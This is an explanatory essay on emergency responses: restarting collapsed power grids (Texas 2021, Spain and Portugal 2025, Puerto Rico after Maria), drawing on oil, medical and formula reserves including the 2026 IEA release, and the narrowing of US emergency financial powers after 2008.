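Before it can generate power, a coal-fired station needs outside electricity to run the pumps that feed the boiler, the fans that supply air and the mills that grind the coal. This equipment can use 5% or more of the station's output, so a 600-megawatt (MW) unit may need about 30 MW to start.

A hydroelectric plant needs far less power to start, because its staff can open the water gates and run the controls from a battery or a small diesel generator. A larger diesel generator can start some gas turbines. When the first unit in a black start fails, the cause is usually simple, such as a flat battery, a faulty diesel engine or a shortage of fuel.

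Operators then use the first unit to energise a line to a larger station, so that the station's pumps and fans can start. Voltage tends to rise at the far end of a long high-voltage line that carries almost no power, and a small generator may be unable to hold it down. Switching on a big transformer also draws a sudden surge of current. Either problem can trip the protective switches and force the operators to start again.

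The generators need customers in order to run steadily, but operators have to add them in small blocks. Each new block slows the generators until the turbines respond, and the grid's frequency falls with their speed. The initial rate of fall is roughly

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the size of the block, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H measures the energy stored in their rotation, in seconds. Take a European island (a small working grid cut off from the rest) with 500 MW of generators and an H of 4. Adding 25 MW makes the frequency fall by about 0.3 hertz (Hz) a second. Adding 100 MW makes it fall by 1.25 Hz a second, so if the turbines take two seconds to respond, it drops from 50 Hz to 47.5 Hz. Many European generators may disconnect at that point, and the island collapses. The same 100 MW would hardly register on a national grid.

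Operators also find it hard to predict how much power a block will draw. Refrigerators and electric heaters normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage they all start together. If half of them would usually be running, their demand is double its usual level.

Finally, operators join the islands. Before they close the switch between two islands, both must have nearly the same voltage and frequency, and their cycles must line up. Otherwise, the surge can damage generators or shut down both islands. The joined grid is more stable and can take larger blocks of load, so restoration speeds up. The order of the steps matters as much as the equipment, which may also be true of restarting AI services that depend on one another.

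*Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes the traditional sequence for restarting a grid, which begins with large power stations, then restores the transmission network, and then local networks. This works only if the large stations and transmission lines are intact. Engineers are working on ways to start from local solar panels and batteries instead, but they would have to coordinate many small sources while the network around those sources keeps changing.

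### Texas, February 2021

Load shedding is meant to avoid the need for a black start. Automatic relays disconnect some customers when a power shortage pulls the frequency down to a set level. This worked in Great Britain in August 2019. Over a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), but the rest of the grid kept running.

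Texas came much closer to a collapse. During a severe freeze, power stations and gas supplies failed across the state. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 15 February, the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, fell to 59.302 Hz. The automatic relays were set to begin cutting demand at 59.3 Hz, so they did not act. Under the grid's rules, generators could disconnect to protect themselves if the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, and it stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

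The frequency recovered mostly because human operators ordered local utilities to disconnect customers. By about 2 a.m. they had ordered cuts of roughly 10,500 MW. The episode exposed a gap in the automatic protection, because a frequency stuck between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz would have let generators disconnect without triggering any relays.

Texas would not necessarily have gone dark within five minutes. If generators had begun to disconnect, the frequency would have fallen below 59.3 Hz and relays would have started cutting demand in stages, by up to a quarter, which might have saved the grid or come too late. Still, the case that intervention prevented a far larger failure is stronger here than for most bank rescues, because it is based on measured frequencies and known relay settings.

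The intervention also did serious harm. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability rules, estimates that Texas lost an average of 34,000 MW of generation for over two days, nearly half the state's highest winter demand that year. Operators cut up to 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to FERC's *Final Report on February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*. Operators had planned to rotate the outages, but they had to cut so much that many districts stayed dark. Some utilities also cut off gas facilities that supplied power stations, which worsened the shortage. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold in unheated homes.

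If the grid had collapsed, the black start might have gone badly. The Wall Street Journal reported that 9 of the state's 13 main black-start units, and 6 of the 15 in reserve, had trouble during the storm, including frozen equipment and low fuel. They did not all fail at once, so some restart would probably have been possible. But a unit's reliability in mild weather is weak evidence of how it would perform in a blackout caused by extreme cold. The federal inquiry recommended a study of whether Texan units would be available in such conditions, according to Mondaq's *FERC and NERC Issue Critical Report on February 2021 Freeze*. Texas also has very few lines to other states, as NBC DFW points out, so its neighbours could have supplied little power for a restart.

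### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely, cutting off about 31,500 MW of demand. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the collapse to rising voltage. Generators in Spain disconnected to avoid damage. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected.

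Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop this. It is designed for power shortages. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. A backstop built for one kind of failure can be useless, or even harmful, in another. The automatic separation from France did keep the blackout from spreading to the rest of Europe.

Operators then had to restart both grids. Times are in Spanish time, an hour ahead of Portugal.

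| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:43 | France supplies power to the first Spanish substation |
| 13:04 | The link with Morocco is live again |
| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants get going |
| 18:36 | A first line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
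| 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission substations are live |
| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95% of its demand back |

Hydroelectric plants with black-start equipment restarted several isolated sections of the Spanish grid, while France and Morocco supplied additional power. Portugal depended on the hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode and the gas-fired plant at Tapada do Outeiro. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), a statement the country's grid operator issued during the blackout, describes reconnecting customers near the two plants first and gradually moving outwards, with priority for hospitals, security forces and transport.

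The first restart attempts at both Portuguese plants failed, so the country had no island running for more than three and a half hours. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a summary of the expert panel's earlier factual report, also mentions that certain lines tripped repeatedly. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the final report adds that several local network operators and large customers had trouble communicating.

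pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* says the panel put the restoration time at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and credited comprehensive restoration procedures. These times match the restoration of the transmission grids, but some customers waited longer. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reports that it took about 18 and a half hours to restore nearly all demand.

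The panel's praise for the procedures deserves some caution, because staff from both affected operators sat on it, although experts from unaffected operators led it. The restart was also helped a great deal because the collapse had left most lines and power stations undamaged and France had a working grid next door. Spain received its first outside power within ten minutes, while Portugal, whose only neighbour was also blacked out, had to wait for its own plants. The Iberian case shows that a black start can restore power to tens of millions of people within a day if the equipment is intact. It is much weaker evidence about an isolated grid or one that a storm has torn down.

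### What tests show about readiness

American rules require each black-start unit to be tested at least every three years. The unit must start without outside power and energise the equipment next to it. The test need not include starting a larger station or supplying customers, because testing those later steps would usually mean disconnecting real customers. Grid controllers practise them in simulators.

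A blackout in South Australia in September 2016 showed how much such tests can miss. Storms and disconnecting wind farms cut power to the whole state, and both power stations contracted to provide a black start failed to do so. According to the national market operator, the first tripped while trying to start its larger turbine, using a different switching sequence from the one in its tests. At the second, the emergency diesel generator broke down soon after starting. The state recovered mainly with power from neighbouring Victoria, and most customers who could be reconnected had electricity again by midnight, about eight hours after the blackout.

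After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended mandatory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to a plant's voltage controls or protection systems, according to Digital Substation. These tests would catch many faults in the first unit to start, but would do less about that day's other problems, such as failed communication, which appear only when many organisations have to work together.

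Portugal also decided to double its number of black-start plants. Its regulator ordered two more, both hydroelectric and due from January 2026, according to Aman Alliance. But the energy executive Pedro Amaral Jorge, quoted by Lusa (2026), warns that more starting points make restoration more complex and could cause a new failure halfway through. The decision and the warning can both be right, because extra plants protect against a unit that will not start, which was Portugal's actual problem, but also create more islands to synchronise.

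Great Britain sets a target for how quickly power must return, rather than only prescribing equipment. By the end of 2026, its system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. The operator therefore has to plan the whole restoration sequence, but it can only use models and partial exercises to check whether it would meet the target. Real tests are rare for any one country, since UKERC counts one or two major blackouts a year worldwide.

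### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 with winds of about 155 miles an hour, two weeks after Hurricane Irma had passed to the north and cut power to over a million people. Maria left all of the island's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers without power. Most large power stations remained usable, but the storm damaged an estimated 80% of the transmission and distribution network. The main stations were on the south coast and most of the demand was in the north, around San Juan, so the lines between them ran over steep, forested mountains. Black start was therefore only a small part of the task, because crews had to rebuild much of the network before they could restore normal supply.

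The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), the public utility, was in no condition to lead this work. It owed about $9 billion, had little cash, and had entered a form of bankruptcy that July. It had neglected tree-trimming and maintenance for years, many experienced workers had left, and it had few spare parts.

After such disasters, American utilities normally rely on mutual aid, sending one another crews and settling the costs later. PREPA did not formally ask mainland utilities for this help until 31 October, nearly six weeks after the storm. Its director, Ricardo Ramos, said he had worried about paying and housing the crews.

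Instead, PREPA had hired Whitefish Energy, a Montana company with two full-time employees when the storm struck. The contract was worth up to $300 million and let Whitefish charge $319 an hour for some line workers, far more than they normally earn. It also included a clause meant to bar the government from auditing the company's costs and profits. Whitefish had not demanded a large payment in advance, and it did bring in several hundred subcontracted workers and repair some important lines. But the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said it had significant concerns about the contract, and the governor told PREPA to cancel it on 29 October, two days before the request for mutual aid.

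FEMA coordinates and pays for much of the federal response to a disaster, but it has no line crews. On 30 September it assigned the grid repairs to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which usually installs emergency generators after a hurricane and had never rebuilt a grid on this scale. The Corps had to find contractors and order poles, cable and transformers while Texas and Florida were recovering from hurricanes too. Federal disaster law also made it hard to pay for anything better than the old grid until Congress relaxed the rules in February 2018.

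For weeks, PREPA, the Corps and their contractors worked with no one in charge of the whole repair. Puerto Rico appointed a coordinator from the New York utility Con Edison only in November. Even then, some parts did not reach repair crews. In January 2018 The Intercept reported that federal officials, with armed security, had entered a PREPA warehouse and found equipment that the crews had been short of.

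After 100 days, about 55% of customers had power. PREPA announced on 14 August 2018, 328 days after the storm, that it had reconnected essentially everyone. By then the patched-up grid had failed again, most seriously in April, when an excavator working near a main line blacked out the whole island.

### Two estimates of the deaths

For almost a year the official death toll was 64. It included only deaths that doctors had attributed to the hurricane on the death certificate, and doctors had little guidance on when to do so. If a kidney patient died because a clinic had no electricity for dialysis, the certificate might list only kidney failure.

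The figure of 2,975 comes from a study that the government of Puerto Rico commissioned from George Washington University. The researchers used records from 2010 to August 2017 to predict how many people would have died from September 2017 to February 2018 without the hurricane, allowing for age, sex, season and local living standards. They subtracted that prediction from the 16,608 deaths recorded. The 95% confidence interval is 2,658 to 3,290.

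That result depends heavily on how many people had left the island. The researchers estimated that the population fell by about 8% in those months, so they expected fewer deaths than usual. If they had assumed that nobody left, their estimate would have been 1,271. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the published interval, but the higher figure is better because Puerto Ricans clearly did leave in large numbers.

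The estimate of 4,645 comes from a Harvard-led survey by Kishore and colleagues, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in May 2018. Early that year, interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died. The answers implied a yearly death rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people between the hurricane and the end of December 2017, compared with 8.8 in the same months of 2016. Applying the difference to the whole population over that period gives 4,645 additional deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 793 to 8,498.

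The survey's interval is wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the storm, and a few more or fewer would have changed the estimate by hundreds of deaths. The survey was valuable when the government was not releasing full death records, but the later study gives a more reliable total because it used every recorded death. The two results are consistent, since the whole interval around 2,975 lies inside the survey's.

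The survey is more informative about causes. Households went an average of 84 days without electricity up to the end of 2017, and respondents blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. Lack of power often caused these disruptions, but so did blocked roads and closed clinics. Neither study estimates how many people would have lived if the grid had come back sooner.

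### How much was geography, and how much organisation

Hurricane Irma hit Florida on 10 September, ten days before Maria reached Puerto Rico, and cut power to about 6.7 million customers, nearly two-thirds of the state's total. Florida Power & Light, the largest utility, restored power to essentially all of its 4.4 million affected customers within ten days. It had spent about $3 billion on strengthening its network since 2006 and had thousands of outside workers waiting before the storm arrived. Despite this fast recovery, 12 residents of a nursing home died after it lost its air conditioning.

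Bad management does not explain the whole gap between ten days and eleven months. Irma had weakened by the time it reached most of Florida's customers, while Maria crossed the middle of Puerto Rico at close to full strength. Florida's crews could drive in from other states and work on flat ground. Puerto Rico's crews and trucks had to come by air and sea through damaged ports and airports, then reach towers in the mountains, sometimes only by helicopter. But some of Florida's advantages were organisational, such as its stronger lines and the agreements that brought in the crews.

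The US Virgin Islands are a better comparison geographically. Like Puerto Rico, they are remote and hilly and their utility was short of money, and Irma and Maria were even stronger when they hit. The Virgin Islands' utility brought in mutual-aid crews early, and restoring power to customers who could safely receive it took about five months, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. This suggests that organisation explains a good part of Puerto Rico's delay, though the Virgin Islands had only about 55,000 customers, so a few hundred line workers made far more difference there.

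Of the failures, the late request for mutual aid is the easiest to put a rough limit on. At most, it delayed every repair by 41 days, an eighth of the 328 days until the last reconnections. For the average customer, the share is larger. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that Puerto Ricans had lost about 3.4 billion customer-hours of electricity by April 2018, or some 94 days per customer, and 41 days is over 40% of that. The real effect must have been smaller, because the first mainland crews could not have started work the day after the storm, and some contractors were already making repairs. The effect of years of neglected maintenance can't be limited in a similar way. Neglect made the grid easier to destroy as well as slower to repair.

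## Strategic reserves and emergency logistics

Puerto Rico's utility had few spare parts when Hurricane Maria struck, so many repairs waited for shipments from the mainland. Governments do store some goods for emergencies, above all oil. In 2026 they drew on their oil reserves more heavily than ever before, after war in the Middle East blocked most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most Gulf oil exports.

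### How the oil reserve system works

The International Energy Agency (IEA), founded in 1974 after the 1973 oil crisis, coordinates the emergency stocks of 32 countries. Each member must hold at least 90 days' worth of its net oil imports, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. A country that imports a million barrels a day more than it exports therefore needs 90 million barrels. Net exporters are exempt. They now include the United States, which still keeps a very large reserve.

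Governments or special agencies own some of the oil, known as public stocks. The rest is obligated industry stocks, which refiners and importers must keep by law. A government releases public stocks by selling or lending them. It releases industry stocks by lowering the legal minimum, which lets companies sell the oil but does not force them to.

In a crisis, IEA staff estimate how much supply the world has lost and how much other producers and commercial stocks can replace. Members then decide within a few days whether to act together, and each contributes in proportion to its oil consumption. The American share is just over 40%. The IEA insists that the system is meant to cover shortages, not to manage prices.

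In the short run, the size of a reserve matters less than how fast the oil can leave it. The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve stores crude in 60 underground salt caverns. Workers get the oil out by pumping water into the bottom of a cavern, which pushes the oil up through a well. According to *Energy Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, the reserve is designed to release 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days, starting within 13 days of an order. It has never come close to that rate, averaging about 1 million barrels a day in the release after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and pipelines, docks and refineries might not be able to take 4.4 million.

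### The 2026 release

The war began on 28 February 2026. By 11 March, oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen to less than a tenth of their previous level, according to IEA (2026). In 2025 the strait had carried about 20 million barrels a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. On 11 March, IEA members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency reserves, which was more than double the previous record but equal to only 20 days of normal oil traffic through the strait.

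Countries eventually pledged 426 million barrels. IEA (2026) lists 280 million from public stocks, 119 million from industry stocks and 28 million from extra production, mostly in Canada. The United States pledged 172 million and Japan 80 million. Asian members could start releasing oil immediately, but American and European oil began to flow only at the end of March, according to an IEA (2026) update.

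| Date | Released so far, million barrels |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | 164 |
| End of July | 300 |
| Early October | 325 |
| 6 November | 349 |
| End of February 2027 (planned) | about 420 |

Government stocks supplied 2.5 million barrels a day in May, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA*. By then, Gulf producers had shut down more than 14 million barrels a day of production, so the reserves replaced less than a fifth of the loss. Releases fell to 0.75 million barrels a day in July, with 100 million of the promised barrels still in storage. Crude had become easier to buy in parts of Asia, and the shortage was shifting to refined fuels.

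By November the disruption had removed 2.8 billion barrels from Gulf supplies, according to the IEA's count in Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026). The 349 million barrels released by then were about one-eighth of that.

### What covered the other seven-eighths

Some Gulf oil reached the market by other routes, such as pipelines to ports outside the strait. The 2.8 billion figure probably already allows for this, because it averages under 11 million barrels a day, while traffic through Hormuz was still down by 13.1 million a day in August. The table gives a rough breakdown of how the world coped with the remaining loss. All rows but the first are estimates based on figures from the IEA and others, which cover slightly different periods.

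| What covered the loss | Million barrels by mid-November |
|---|---|
| IEA emergency stocks | 349 |
| Other stocks | 20–180 |
| Surplus expected before the war | about 1,000 |
| Lower consumption than in 2025 | about 850 |
| Other producers, and errors in the rows above | about 400–600 |

The surplus was mostly luck. In December 2025 the IEA had expected supply in 2026 to exceed demand by nearly 4 million barrels a day, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026). Most of that oil would have gone into storage, so the world could lose it without cutting consumption. The same war would have caused a much worse shortage in a year without a surplus.

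The estimate for other stocks is uncertain because the available counts disagree. Schuler (2026), in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*, reports that the IEA found world stocks 509 million barrels below their pre-war level at the end of September. Subtracting the emergency releases leaves a fall of about 180 million barrels in other stocks. But the data firm Kpler, which uses satellite images, put the total fall at about 370 million barrels by early December, barely more than the emergency releases alone.

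The IEA forecast in November that world oil consumption would be about 2.7 million barrels a day lower in 2026 than in 2025. Some of the decline comes from people and firms that could no longer afford fuel, which is the kind of damage a reserve is meant to limit. Gulf News' *Middle East crisis poses unprecedented threat to global energy security* quotes the IEA's warning that consumers were absorbing more of the shock as other buffers ran down.

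The release therefore achieved more than the figure of an eighth of the loss suggests. Without those 349 million barrels, consumers would have had to make cuts about 40% larger than they did. That is an upper limit, because higher prices would also have drawn out more production and private stocks. Even so, the IEA wrote in March that reopening the strait mattered more than any release.

### Too little diesel

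Most of the released oil was crude, which has to be refined before vehicles can use it. The American reserve holds only crude. European countries released more refined products, partly because European Union rules require members to keep at least a third of their stocks in that form.

By autumn the worst shortage was of diesel. Middle Eastern exports of refined products averaged 1.9 million barrels a day in September, down from 4.7 million before the war. Russia, whose refineries Ukraine was attacking, also exported less. Together the two regions exported 1.3 million barrels a day less diesel and similar fuel than a year earlier. By November diesel cost more than $200 a barrel, about twice as much as crude.

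IEA members plan to release about 15 million barrels of diesel over the winter, almost all from French and German public stocks, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026). They expect to release 4–5 million barrels in January, or about 150,000 a day, which is a ninth of September's shortfall. Their public diesel stocks total over 200 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026), so they could release more. But even using all of those stocks would replace the missing exports for only about five months.

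Crude was no longer scarce by then. World supply exceeded demand in October for the first time since the war began. Yet more than half of the 71 million barrels planned for release from November to February is American crude. Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had pressed its allies for faster releases to lower fuel prices before the November elections. JPMorgan analysts thought the resulting deal mostly sped up earlier pledges. The diesel releases address a real shortage, but the crude releases are harder to justify and look more like price management, which the IEA says is not the purpose of its system.

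### What a release does to prices

A simple estimate of how much a release lowers the oil price is

price fall ≈ (R ÷ Q) ÷ E

where R is the amount released per day, Q is daily world consumption, and E is the combined response of buyers and other producers to price. An E of 0.2 means that a 10% rise in price would close a gap of 2% between supply and demand. In May 2026, R was about 2.5 million barrels a day and Q a little over 100 million. With an E of 0.2, the release lowered the price by about 12%. By September and October, with the flow down to about 0.3 million barrels a day, the same calculation gives only 1.5%.

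These figures depend heavily on E, which economists cannot measure precisely. Both effects double if E is 0.1 and halve if it is 0.4. The formula also leaves out changes in private companies' own stocks. The benefit is smaller if companies buy the released oil and store it, or if they keep less oil in normal times because they expect the government to step in.

In a 2020 study of earlier American releases, the economists Lutz Kilian and Xiaoqing Zhou used a statistical model of the world oil market that accounted for private storage. They concluded that releases do lower prices, though usually by modest amounts. The US Treasury estimated in July 2022 that that year's releases had cut American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, including 13 to 31 cents from the American reserve alone. Petrol had reached $5 a gallon that June, so the saving was less than a tenth. The Treasury was assessing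 its own government's policy, but its estimates are close to what the formula predicts.

The price change on the day of an announcement, which event studies use to assess central-bank promises, can badly misstate the effect of an oil release in either direction, because other news moves the price too. In January 1991 the IEA activated a release just as American-led forces began bombing Iraq, and crude fell by about a third in a day. Most of that fall reflected relief that the war was going well and that Saudi oil fields were safe. The United States sold only 17.3 million barrels. On 1 March 2022 the IEA announced a release of 60 million barrels, and crude rose by about 8% because the war in Ukraine was getting worse and traders thought the release too small.

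Oil prices may move before a release is announced, as they can with central-bank promises. Crude fell by about 7% when President Biden announced a release of 180 million barrels on 31 March 2022, but news of the plan had leaked the evening before. A large release can also raise the price at first if traders take it as a sign that officials know the shortage is serious.

US petrol prices peaked at $4.56 a gallon in 2026, below the 2022 record, and had fallen to $3.49 by 1 December, according to Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*. The article credits releases from the stockpile with limiting the price rise. It attributes the recent fall to cheaper oil futures, better refinery output and the usual seasonal drop in demand, so little of that fall can be credited to the reserve.

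### The American reserve at the end of 2026

The US oil reserve fell from 415.4 million barrels on 20 March to 270.5 million on 27 November, its lowest level since 1982, when the government was still filling it. Analysts expect it to fall to about 240 million. Many suspect that the reserve is already close to the minimum it needs to operate. Oil also comes out more slowly as the caverns empty.

GAO had warned at the end of May, about two months after American oil began to flow, that the reserve's ability to do its job was at risk. Officials told its auditors that they were holding the equipment together with "Band-Aids". The reserve had a maintenance backlog of about $230 million, while the Energy Department had spent an average of $11 million a year on major maintenance, not counting a $1.4 billion renovation project. Officials dropped one of the four storage sites from that project entirely.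 At another site, more than 70% of the wells were moderately or severely deformed. A well that failed without warning in 2024 may have lost as much as 400,000 barrels.

The reserve probably cannot reach its design rate of 4.4 million barrels a day. Its specialists found in 2023 that seven of its eight delivery streams could not run at their required maximum, either because gas had built up in the oil or because too little oil was left. Each release also dissolves some of the salt walls of the caverns, which engineers designed for only about five complete emptyings. Most can still be emptied at least four more times, so the wells and pipes are the more urgent problem.

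The government lent the oil instead of selling it. Companies have promised to return 216 million barrels for the 172 million they borrow, starting in early 2027, according to Libnanews' *Pétrole : la réserve stratégique américaine au plus bas depuis 1982* (2026). This is a good return, but the reserve fills about six times more slowly than it was designed to empty. Even with all the equipment working, the returns would take about ten months, and the reserve would be short of oil for much of that time. The returns will also take oil off the market, so higher prices in later years will offset part of the price relief in 2026.

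An oil reserve shrinks with use, whereas a central bank can always create more money, though this may later cause inflation or moral hazard. The IEA says its stocks can prevent panic buying even when nobody uses them, much as some central-bank promises worked without being drawn on. However, a promise of oil cannot make up for a physical shortage, and anyone can check each week how much is left in the American reserve.

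### Masks and ventilators in 2020

The US Strategic National Stockpile, a federal store of medicines and medical equipment, handed out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Congress and the health department never replaced most of them because they prioritized drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax and smallpox.

When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 masks and 30 million simpler surgical ones. Together these were little more than 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that the health department had estimated a severe pandemic could require in a year. By early April 2020 the stockpile had sent out 11.7 million N95 masks, fewer than one for each of the country's roughly 18 million health workers. About 90% of its protective equipment was gone, and officials were keeping the rest for federal staff. States bid against one another for new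 supplies, and many nurses wore the same mask for days.

The stockpile had more than 16,000 ventilators ready to use, plus about 2,000 that did not work after a maintenance contract had lapsed. It had delivered 7,920 by early April. The nationwide shortage that officials feared did not happen, mainly because fewer patients needed ventilators than forecast. Hospitals can also use a ventilator for one patient after another and send it to another city when the local wave has passed. A few thousand ventilators can therefore help far more patients than there are machines, while a mask protects one person for a shift or two.

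### The infant formula airlift of 2022

The United States had no reserve of infant formula when Abbott, the largest American producer, closed its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, in February 2022 after some babies who had drunk its products fell ill with bacterial infections. The plant had made about a fifth of the country's formula. Import rules and tariffs had kept most foreign brands out, so other suppliers could not quickly fill the gap.

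The government announced an airlift and compulsory orders to ingredient suppliers on 18 May, three months after the closure. The first military flight landed four days later with about 35 tonnes of formula for babies with allergies to cow's milk, enough to fill half a million bottles. The White House said the shipment would cover 15% of the immediate need for such medical formula, which was a real help to babies who could tolerate nothing else.

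By 24 July the flights had brought in the equivalent of about 61 million 8-ounce bottles of formula. At three and a half bottles a day each, that would have fed about 280,000 babies for the nine weeks since the first flight. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, and most drink at least some formula, so the airlift met a modest part of the total need.

Shops were also slow to restock. Roughly 30% of powdered formula products were still out of stock in early July, according to the market research firm IRI, compared with about 10% before the recall. The Sturgis plant had reopened on 4 June, but a storm flooded it less than two weeks later and it did not restart until July. Aircraft can move formula across the Atlantic in a day, but somebody first has to find a factory with spare formula, check that the formula is safe and get it to the airport. Regulators probably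 added more to the supply by letting foreign producers sell in the United States than the flights did, since those producers could then send much larger amounts by sea.

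## Emergency legal powers and how they were narrowed

A state can have the money, goods and crews for a rescue and still lack the legal power to use them. During the formula shortage, the American government could order ingredient suppliers to serve formula makers first because a 1950 law allowed it. After 2008, and again in 2020, Congress restricted several of the powers officials had used to rescue the financial system. Meanwhile, presidents have stretched two other powers, over industry and electricity.

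### A lending power from the Depression

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve lend to firms that are not banks. In July 1932 President Hoover vetoed a bill that would have let the Reconstruction Finance Corporation lend more widely. Senator Carter Glass then proposed giving a similar power to the Federal Reserve, according to Business Law Today's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*. Congress passed his amendment, which became law on 21 July.

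The law left most of the judgement to officials. Five members of the Federal Reserve Board had to agree that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", the borrower had to be unable to get enough credit elsewhere, and the loan had to be secured to the Reserve Bank's satisfaction. The Reserve Banks made 123 such loans by 1936, worth only about $1.5 million in total. The power then went unused for more than seven decades (Sastry, 2018), although Congress widened the acceptable collateral in 1991 so that securities firms could borrow in a panic.

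In March 2008 the Federal Reserve Board used its emergency lending power under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act to authorise a $29 billion loan for JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Bear Stearns (Fettig 2008, *The History of a Powerful Paragraph*). On 16 September, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, it approved an $85 billion loan to the insurer AIG. In return the government took 79.9% of AIG's shares.

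Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued, and in 2015 a judge ruled that section 13(3) had not allowed the government to take the shares. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have got nothing. Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* calls this the first time a court decisively rebuked one of the government's responses to the crisis. Less than two years later, in *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit threw out that ruling because shareholders had no standing to bring the claim. The courts therefore never settled whether the government had acted legally.

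### The dispute over Lehman

Federal Reserve officials say they had no legal power to save Lehman. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, said that the firm's collateral was worth less than it needed to borrow, and that the Fed cannot make unsecured loans.

The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), which draws on the records of two official investigations. In *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (2018), he estimates that Lehman needed $84 billion and had at least $114 billion of assets that the Fed's existing facility for investment banks would have accepted. On those figures, the collateral could have lost a quarter of its value before the Fed lost any money.

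Ball also found that officials talked at length about lending to Lehman before it failed but hardly mentioned collateral or legal authority until afterwards. He thinks they more likely let it fail because of political opposition to bailouts, the influence of Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, and a belief that the damage would be smaller than it was.

Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Fed could legally lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. The legal objection is the weakest, because section 13(3) did not then mention solvency and a loan can be well secured even if the borrower is insolvent. The other two are harder to answer, because if Lehman's property assets were worth much less than it claimed, creditors would have kept leaving and the loan would have had to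 grow. Officials' silence about legal authority is also ambiguous, since they spent the weekend before the bankruptcy looking for a private buyer and may have thought the legal answer obvious. Ball makes a better case that the Fed could have lent than that lending would have prevented the panic.

Some legal scholars doubt that section 13(3) was ever much of a barrier. One, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…*, calls the idea that it constrained officials "pure spin", because the power was so broad and nobody had an obvious way to challenge its use in court. If these scholars are right, officials' willingness to act mattered more than the wording of the law.

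### What Congress took away

The Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010 rewrote section 13(3). Under it, the Fed may now lend only through programmes open to many firms, and it may not lend to insolvent borrowers. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance, and the Fed must report to Congress within a week. Under a 2015 Fed rule, "many" means at least five eligible firms.

These limits would have ruled out the loans for Bear Stearns and AIG. A firm in AIG's position would now go through bankruptcy, or the FDIC would wind it up under a procedure that has never been used. Some members of Congress still thought the Act left the Fed too much discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

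Three other financial powers changed in a similar way.

| Power | Before | Use | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | A Treasury fund from 1934, meant to steady the dollar | Guaranteed money-market funds from September 2008 | Congress banned further guarantees of these funds in October 2008, then lifted the ban from March to December 2020 |
| FDIC guarantee of bank debt | The FDIC had to handle a failing bank at the lowest cost to its fund, unless officials invoked the systemic risk exception | From October 2008 the FDIC guaranteed new debt across the industry, $346 billion at the peak, and lost about $150 million on it | Since 2010 the exception has covered only banks that have already failed, and a new debt guarantee needs a vote of Congress |
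| Lending facilities of 2020 | Section 13(3), with $454 billion from Congress to absorb losses | The Fed bought corporate bonds and lent to mid-sized companies and to state and local bodies | In December 2020 Congress took back $429 billion and restricted the Treasury from funding the same facilities again |

The systemic risk exception dates from 1991. Regulators can invoke it only if the cheapest way to handle a failing bank would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must agree that it would. Regulators read this rule about failing banks broadly when they applied it to a whole industry, including healthy banks. The Government Accountability Office found some support for that reading in 2010 but suggested that Congress clarify the law.

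### Two powers that grew

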